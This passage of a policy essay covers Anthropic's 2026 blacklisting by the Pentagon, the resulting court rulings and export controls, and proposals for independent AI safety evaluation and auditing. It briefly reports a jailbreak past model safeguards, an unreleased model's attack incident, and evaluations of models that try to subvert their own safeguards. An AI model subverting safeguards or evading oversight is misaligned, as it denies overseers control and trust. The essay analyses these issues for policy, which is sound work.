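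Pressure on customers is powerful because a small threat is enough. Suppose that a defence contractor saves $5 million a year by using Claude and has Pentagon business worth $500 million a year. It should drop Claude if

chance of losing the Pentagon's business × value of that business > saving from using Claude

so any chance above 1 per cent is enough. The contractor has no need to find out whether the threat is lawful. If a court strikes it down six months later, Anthropic will already have lost the customer.

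### The frictions of 2025

Anthropic had a partisan reputation in Washington well before its dispute with the Pentagon. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in 2024 Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". In 2025 he opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws and criticised the administration's approach to chip exports. The company hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser. By September officials were also unhappy that Anthropic's usage policy hindered surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service.

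In October, when David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks treated the praise as evidence against Anthropic. He replied, "All we needed to know", and accused the company of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

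Amodei answered the next day with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which listed what he and the administration agreed on. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, supported his efforts to expand energy supply, and offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. It had hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. He wrote that the proposed ban on state AI laws was a single disagreement, and that the Senate had rejected it by 99 votes to 1. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude less politically biased than most of its main competitors.

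404 Media thought he was grovelling, but he did not give up any policy. He seems to have wanted to show that Anthropic disagreed with the administration on particular questions but was not its opponent. In December he met Trump officials and several senators for the same purpose, but by then Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about a contract.

### "All lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin gives the fullest account of that argument in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and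 allowed offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

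Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect them. On weapons, he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Any engineer might set the limit on weapons, but the limit on surveillance is closer to policy advocacy because it depends on the view that surveillance law has fallen behind. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

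On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Amodei then published a long essay on AI abuses by governments and discussed the subject with *The New York Times*, while Hegseth said publicly that he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Amodei's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

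Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

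Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The first law lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

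Anthropic won the first round in California on 26 March, when Lin suspended the designation under the first law, Hegseth's ban on contractors and Trump's order to the agencies. On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The United States was by then at war with Iran. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

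In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused the first law. She found that the statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions and that the government had not shown it would have acted the same way without them. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. Michael had also written that the risk grew because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

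Her ruling did not settle who should set the limits on military AI. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and she did not order it to buy Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not decide the company's claim of viewpoint discrimination. She also ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none at all.

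On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, contractors could either accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

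The two decisions are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the government's motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a hostile motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that the 2018 law requires only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. But the courts disagree about retaliation, perhaps partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's sweeping ban, which are hard to explain by a disagreement over one clause. The appeals court was judging a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work.

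The loss mattered more to Anthropic's customers than the win. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to put contractors at risk. By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Palantir-built Maven Smart System.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

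### The government's case

An elected government has a good claim to decide how its armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But if it supplies something that missions depend on and keeps control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure the product will work when they need it.

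The Pentagon had some evidence for this worry. Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Michael also said under oath that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The appeals court thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

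Lin looked at much of the same evidence and found it weak. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had fixed the problem promptly. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. Michael said in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a mission, but he dropped the claim from his next declaration a week later. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

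The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might train hidden limits into a future version. Testing would not fully rule this out, because testers can try only so many situations, but the same is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others, so its case rested on whether it could trust Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement would have forbidden a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write advertisements. That is much harder to justify than a military department's refusal to buy from a company it doesn't trust, which may be reasonable. The Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

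### The June export controls

While both cases were going on, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. The company shut off access on 12 June. Masnick (2026) wrote on the blog Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards, and that the government had learned of it from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. He pointed out that venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering Trump for doing it.

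Combs (2026) reported in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* that the restrictions had surprised analysts and technology experts. The evidence of a real security concern is stronger here than in the Pentagon case, although suspicion was natural after February. Amazon partly owned Anthropic and had no obvious reason to help the administration hurt it. Anthropic had also spent two months telling governments how much damage models of this class could do in the wrong hands. Officials who believed that warning had grounds to act when someone got past the safeguards.

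The remedy was drastic and there was no established procedure, which still left room for abuse. The government lifted the restrictions around 1 July, ending what CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* called a "weekslong dispute". The public record of this episode is much thinner than the court record on the Pentagon, so the mix of motives is harder to judge.

### Which cause did what

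The contract dispute is enough to explain why Anthropic lost its work for the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, so a company on good terms with the White House would probably have lost the contract too if it had insisted on the same two limits. But the dispute doesn't explain why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. Government lawyers also said that the Pentagon would have worried about secret changes to Claude whatever contract Anthropic signed, which suggests that the contract terms were not the only problem.

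Anthropic's public criticism better explains the timing and breadth of the punishment, as Lin found. The criticism that gave offence was mainly about surveillance, weapons and the Pentagon's terms. In the passages Lin quotes from the department's case, Michael does not complain about SB 53, state AI laws or political donations. But in an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

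He may be right that the company's reputation made a compromise harder. Trump and Hegseth both used the language that Sacks had used in 2025, and officials who already thought of Anthropic as a political opponent would have been quicker to see its refusal as defiance. Nobody can measure how much this contributed. But the two limits came from Anthropic's safety policy, so less lobbying would not have prevented the disagreement, though it might have made the reaction milder.

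Genuine security concerns probably played some part in both disputes, but the Pentagon's behaviour makes it hard to believe they drove the wider ban. Officials who thought Anthropic might sabotage them would not have tried to sign a contract with it the next day. In April senior White House officials also discussed working with the company on Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying the model.

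### The account in numbers

| Cost | Size | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | A ceiling, not money already received |
| Defence-related sales | 50 to 100 per cent | Anthropic's forecast if the measures had stood in full |
| Total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" | The same forecast |
| 1789 Capital's investment | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Money that the firm decided not to invest |
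| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days off the market | Lost sales unknown |

The $200 million contract was worth about 26 hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averaged about $183 million a day. The forecast of lost revenue was much larger. If it meant $3 billion, for example, that would be about 16 days of revenue. But Anthropic made the forecast to show what would happen without the court's protection, and Lin's injunction prevented part of the loss. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that the billions are the company's own estimate, not damages set by a court.

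Some of the harm did happen. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic had been worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them worried about being associated with it.

1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned its planned investment in Anthropic because of the dispute. Anthropic could easily do without the money, since even $900 million would have been only about 1 per cent of what it raised in its November listing.

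The loss from the export controls depends on how much customers would have spent on the two withdrawn models. If revenue grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters, Anthropic was taking in about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, the company lost about $240 million, less whatever customers spent on older models instead. This calculation is illustrative, but it suggests that the controls could have cost Anthropic more than the entire Pentagon agreement was worth.

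Anthropic's business still grew quickly. Amodei put its revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion in October 2025. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, more than nine times as much. The government's lawyers cited the company's growth as evidence that it had suffered no stigma. Lin gave this little weight because the growth they cited came after her injunction. The growth also doesn't show that the company's stance attracted customers, since better models would have brought them in anyway.

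Other gains are also hard to quantify. In June California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a partnership to use Anthropic's AI in state government. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes it as part of his plan to make the state a testing ground. The deal brings Anthropic welcome business, but Newsom is a prominent Democrat, so it does not make the company look less partisan. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies filed a court brief warning that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. The brief suggests that Anthropic's stance helped its reputation among people it might want to hire, although their support does not measure recruitment.

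The refusal is also harder to dismiss as marketing than holding back Mythos was, because Anthropic risked losing billions of dollars to keep two restrictions that affected few of its other customers. This is good evidence that the company meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would accept similar losses to slow down its research.

Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action", a risk that investors had already seen in June.

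### OpenAI's Pentagon deal

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It had rushed to reach a deal without the constraints that Anthropic wanted. The war with Iran began hours after the announcement. In his leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the Pentagon of telling "straight up lies" about them. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken the business that Anthropic had lost.

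The deal kept OpenAI out of the dispute and gave it access to a large customer, but it weakened OpenAI's position. The company appeared to profit from a competitor's punishment, which makes its statements about responsible military use easier to doubt. It also gave up some of its freedom to object later. If OpenAI decides that a lawful use of its models is too dangerous, Henderson's warning will apply to it as well, because the Pentagon now has a precedent for punishing a supplier that refuses.

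The episode also counts against Anthropic's theory that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt safer practices. The Pentagon already had agreements to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on GenAI.mil, and it found a willing supplier despite Anthropic's refusal. A shared refusal would have been much harder for Hegseth to overcome.

The two limits also did not keep Anthropic out of the war. The military kept using Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks collapsed. In June Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether Claude had played any part in an attack on a school in Minab, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people. He added that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Although only Anthropic was blacklisted, both companies therefore bear some of the reputational risk of military work.

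### The autumn thaw

On 2 September Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had imposed the export controls, said Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, called this a remarkable turnaround. A White House meeting the same month was another sign of better relations.

The Pentagon did not join in. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Michael wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, he told CNBC that it was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained about terms of service that ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions sound broader than the two limits in the court record. The shares were already falling when he spoke. Steve Bannon, Trump's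 former strategist, complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messages better.

Ten days later Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in his proposals for federal legislation, though he still wanted binding law. InfoCom reports that he also asked the government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres outside China. Trump has used competition with China to argue for lighter rules. Amodei responds that a more secure lead would give American companies time to be careful.

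## Ways of separating the roles

Anthropic might reduce suspicion of its reports by lobbying less, although that would not have prevented its dispute with the Pentagon. Some of the suspicion comes from roles that Anthropic could give up, hand to someone else or open to outside checks.

### Giving up political work

In December 2025 Leicht advised Anthropic to lobby somewhat less, put less distance between itself and the administration, keep its political funding close to the industry norm, and avoid funding groups that depend too heavily on one laboratory. He reasoned that many people can campaign for a law, but very few can report with authority on what frontier models are doing.

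He also thought the lobbying was worth less than it seemed. He expected future AI laws to pass as one side's victory rather than as a compromise, so the endorsement of a company caught between the sides would be of little use. He suspected that SB 53 would have passed anyway.

Leicht raised the main objection himself. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world within a few years, so Congress may make the decisions that matter long before a reputation for neutrality could develop. He conceded that a change of course would bring very little benefit in the next few years, because opponents would not believe it. He still recommended it because he expected the argument over AI to last much longer.

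The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon the decisive choices will be made. Suppose a mature reputation would do twice as much good as lobbying does now. Giving up the lobbying then makes sense only if the reputation has a better than even chance of maturing before those choices. That is reasonable to expect if AI politics will go on for decades, but much harder to expect if, as Amodei thinks, AI agents could be capable of catastrophic damage within a year.

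Anthropic instead donated to Public First Action. But it could cut whatever political work looks partisan and still argue for laws and give them visible industry support. In the experiments on scientists, endorsing a presidential candidate reduced trust more than supporting most policies did.

### Moving a role outside the company

Leicht suggested that Anthropic's leaders might copy Greg Brockman, whose personal gifts to a super PAC left OpenAI with some "plausible deniability". That deniability proved weak, as the objections of OpenAI's own employees showed. Anthropic has a further problem because the employees who donate include people who produce its safety findings, such as Evan Hubinger. Many newspapers forbid their reporters to give money to candidates, but California law bars employers from controlling their employees' politics, so Anthropic could only ask its researchers not to donate.

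Research is easier to move outside the company. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980, and the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each pay about half of its core budget. In the late 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine soot to early deaths. The institute commissioned an independent team to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main findings, which went against the industry's interests. The Anthropic Institute, by contrast, is part of Anthropic, the company it reports on.

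An AI version would need money from several developers and a government, and a board that none of them controlled. It would still depend on the developers for data. It might also be too slow, since the soot reanalysis took about three years and frontier models are out of date within months.

Releasing data to outside researchers addresses selective publication more directly, because the company no longer chooses the questions. But the company can still choose the researchers, delay the data or review the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act limits that control for the largest online platforms. A national regulator vets researchers who want to study a platform's risks, and can require the platform to give them data. A similar rule for chatbots would need stronger privacy protection, because people tell chatbots things they would not post publicly.

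### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators address the conflict between selling a model and reporting on its dangers. An outside tester usually examines a nearly finished model, and the developer may control what the tester publishes. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, which disclosed this at the top (METR, 2026). An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and ask staff why they made a decision.

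Amodei compared the idea to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors answer to a government, and the bank can't choose them or send them away. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had grown too deferential to the banks.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make Claude misbehave, assess its alignment and test its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture expects to match the $1 billion that Anthropic is putting into such work. Spread over five years, Anthropic's $1 billion comes to about $200 million a year. That is little more than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so money is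 not the main obstacle.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture to evaluate its AI's safety was awkward because the two companies were business partners. That same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what would make evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they asked that frontier companies not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. When they formed it in December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A damning report by Faculty, which Accenture owns, would therefore hurt a product that Accenture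 helps to sell.

The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so outside pressure may have improved the terms.

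The right to announce a redaction matters because it lets readers know that something is missing. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, which covers the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

David Sacks and other critics doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR is one such tie. He brings METR useful knowledge, but he may end up judging former colleagues.

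### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September too. In November OpenAI announced pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-level". Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. They take no payment, but OpenAI must approve each of them and decides on any request for further access. Transluce controls its own report, except that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

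The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The board committee will at least see those results, which is better than only the team that built the model seeing them.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish something an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

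Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said she thought only two of the four groups could really talk to employees, and noted that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

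A company can reasonably screen visitors for security risks, but it is much harder to defend choosing which employees they hear from, because the employees it would rather keep quiet are often the ones worth hearing. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but he noted that none of them will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He thought Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looked a lot like contract work.

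Even with good access, outside evaluators may not get good answers. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that evaluators can often learn little from test results about how a model behaves outside the test.

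### Levels of assurance

An evaluator's report is easier to use if readers know how much the evaluator had to trust the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The third goes further, and at the fourth auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and, soon, the second for the most advanced developers.

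By that description, METR's access at Anthropic seems to be approaching the second level, while Transluce's six-week review of selected tests at OpenAI is closer to the first. Such a label would have helped readers in September and November, when the two companies used "embedded" for quite different arrangements.

Brundage and colleagues also set conditions for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and choose their own tests. Standard contracts would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. A finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, which could happen within days of a change to the model.

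Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from its proposals. This is also a conflict of interest, but its conditions would bind those organisations as well as the developers.

### When the seller pays for the assessment

Credit ratings show why the contract matters. Until the early 1970s, investors paid agencies such as Moody's for opinions on how likely a borrower was to default. The agencies then began charging the borrowers instead. Banks that packaged home loans into securities could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

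Shopping around can mislead buyers even when every assessor is honest. Suppose that each of three evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault in an AI model, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that consults all three and publishes only the best report can show a clean one whenever at least one evaluator misses the fault:

chance of a clean report = 1 − (1 − chance that one evaluator misses the fault)^(number of evaluators)

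With these numbers it is 49 per cent. Requiring companies to publish every assessment they commission would remove this advantage, even if they still chose and paid the evaluators.

More evaluators would be useful, but competition among them doesn't necessarily improve their assessments. An article in Fortune (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a market in independent verification, which would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. However, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a third large credit rating agency, grew, its older rivals' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Charlie Bullock feared a similar effect from unlicensed AI evaluators.

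Licensing auditors helps only if someone checks their work and can withdraw the licence. US regulators had recognised the big rating agencies for decades before the 2008 crash, and that recognition mostly guaranteed them customers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. They would model it on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal.

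The evidence for assigning evaluators is better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment. The results may also not carry over fully to AI, because smoke is easier to measure than a model's intentions.

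Tech Policy Press published a similar plan for AI, in which an independent non-profit would select the assessors and pay them from a shared fund. Anthropic supports part of this idea, saying that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Developers would find it harder to give up choosing their evaluators than to give up paying them. They would have to share their most valuable secrets with outsiders they had not chosen, and an administration that disliked a company could send it hostile evaluators. After its year with the Pentagon, Anthropic would have reason to worry about that. Assigning evaluators at random from an accredited list would protect against bias both for and against the company. The list would have to be long enough to make the selection meaningfully random, and few organisations can do this work at present.

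Shareholders could also put pressure on the companies. In January Brundage told Fortune (2026) that shareholders might sue a listed developer without safety auditors if something went wrong and the share price fell. Anthropic has been in that position since November.

### Duties to report and test

Legal duties to report incidents ease the conflict between warning the public and campaigning for rules, because a required report reflects the company's motives less than a voluntary one. In the earlier example, a warning from a neutral laboratory raised a lawmaker's estimate of danger to 67 per cent, but one from an alarm-seeking company raised it only to 21 per cent. A law that defined reportable incidents precisely enough would make the company's reports as informative as the laboratory's. Most of the benefit depends on that precision, because if the company could still follow its own inclinations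 in a fifth of cases, its reports would raise the estimate only to about 46 per cent.

California's SB 53 already imposes a reporting duty. In October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Six companies promised in the White House accord of September to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

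Yann LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. A registry would be useful even if he is right, because engineers learn from recorded failures.

A duty to report can discourage a company from looking for problems, so it works better alongside compulsory testing. It also matters who receives the reports. The US aviation regulator began collecting pilots' accounts of near misses in 1975, but pilots feared punishment, and NASA took over the following year. AI developers might be just as wary of the Commerce Department after June's export controls.

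Reporting incidents takes staff time, and defining them broadly would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones. A reporting duty also does not end the political conflict, because developers will lobby over what counts as an incident. The terms for outside evaluators in Anthropic's own draft bill caused a similar argument.

### Disclosing the interest

The easiest remedy is for a company to state its interest each time it gives a warning. In Crawford and Sobel's model this should be enough, because listeners who know a source's bias are not misled on average. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), reports an experiment in which real listeners did worse than the model predicts.

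Participants saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and guessed how much money they held, with advice from others who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Half of the guessers whose advisers were paid for high guesses learned about that arrangement.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
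| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the conflicted advisers exaggerate more, by $4 on average. The guessers discounted the advice more, by $6.02 instead of $3.35, but this offset only $2.67 of the extra exaggeration. Their guesses therefore rose by $1.33, which helped the advisers that disclosure was meant to restrain. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they felt free to push harder once they had given fair warning, and because they expected listeners to mark their advice down.

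The advisers in the experiment were strangers with no reputation to protect, and nobody else checked the jars, so a developer that exaggerates has more to lose than they did. But the guessers knew which way their advisers were biased, and someone listening to Anthropic may not.

Disclosure can do more good before a conflict of interest exists, when it can still lead people to avoid one. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could decline a payment that created a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose accepting it. A rule requiring evaluators to publish their business with AI developers might likewise lead some to give up that business.

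### The remedies compared

Some of the remedies depend on others. Without a legal right to access, evaluators rely on the company's goodwill and can lose access when they most need it. A reporting duty is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can see what happened.

| Remedy | Conflict it eases | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less political work | Advocacy against factual authority | Commercial pressure | Lost influence over laws, perhaps at the decisive time |
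| Giving by individuals | Company's name against partisan money | Public link between donor and firm | Researchers' own credibility |
| Arm's-length research | Sales against candid findings | Dependence on company data | Slower results |
| Data for outsiders | Selective publication | Company control, unless a regulator grants access | Privacy risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Sales against safety reporting | Company's choice of evaluator and terms | Exposure of trade secrets |
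| Assigned evaluators, pooled pay | Evaluators' wish to please the client | Weak tests, too few experts | Less control over who comes in |
| Duties to report and test | Suspicion about why a company warns | Lobbying over definitions | Compliance, trivial reports |
| Disclosure of interests | Hidden motives | The motives themselves | Little money, but possibly more exaggeration |
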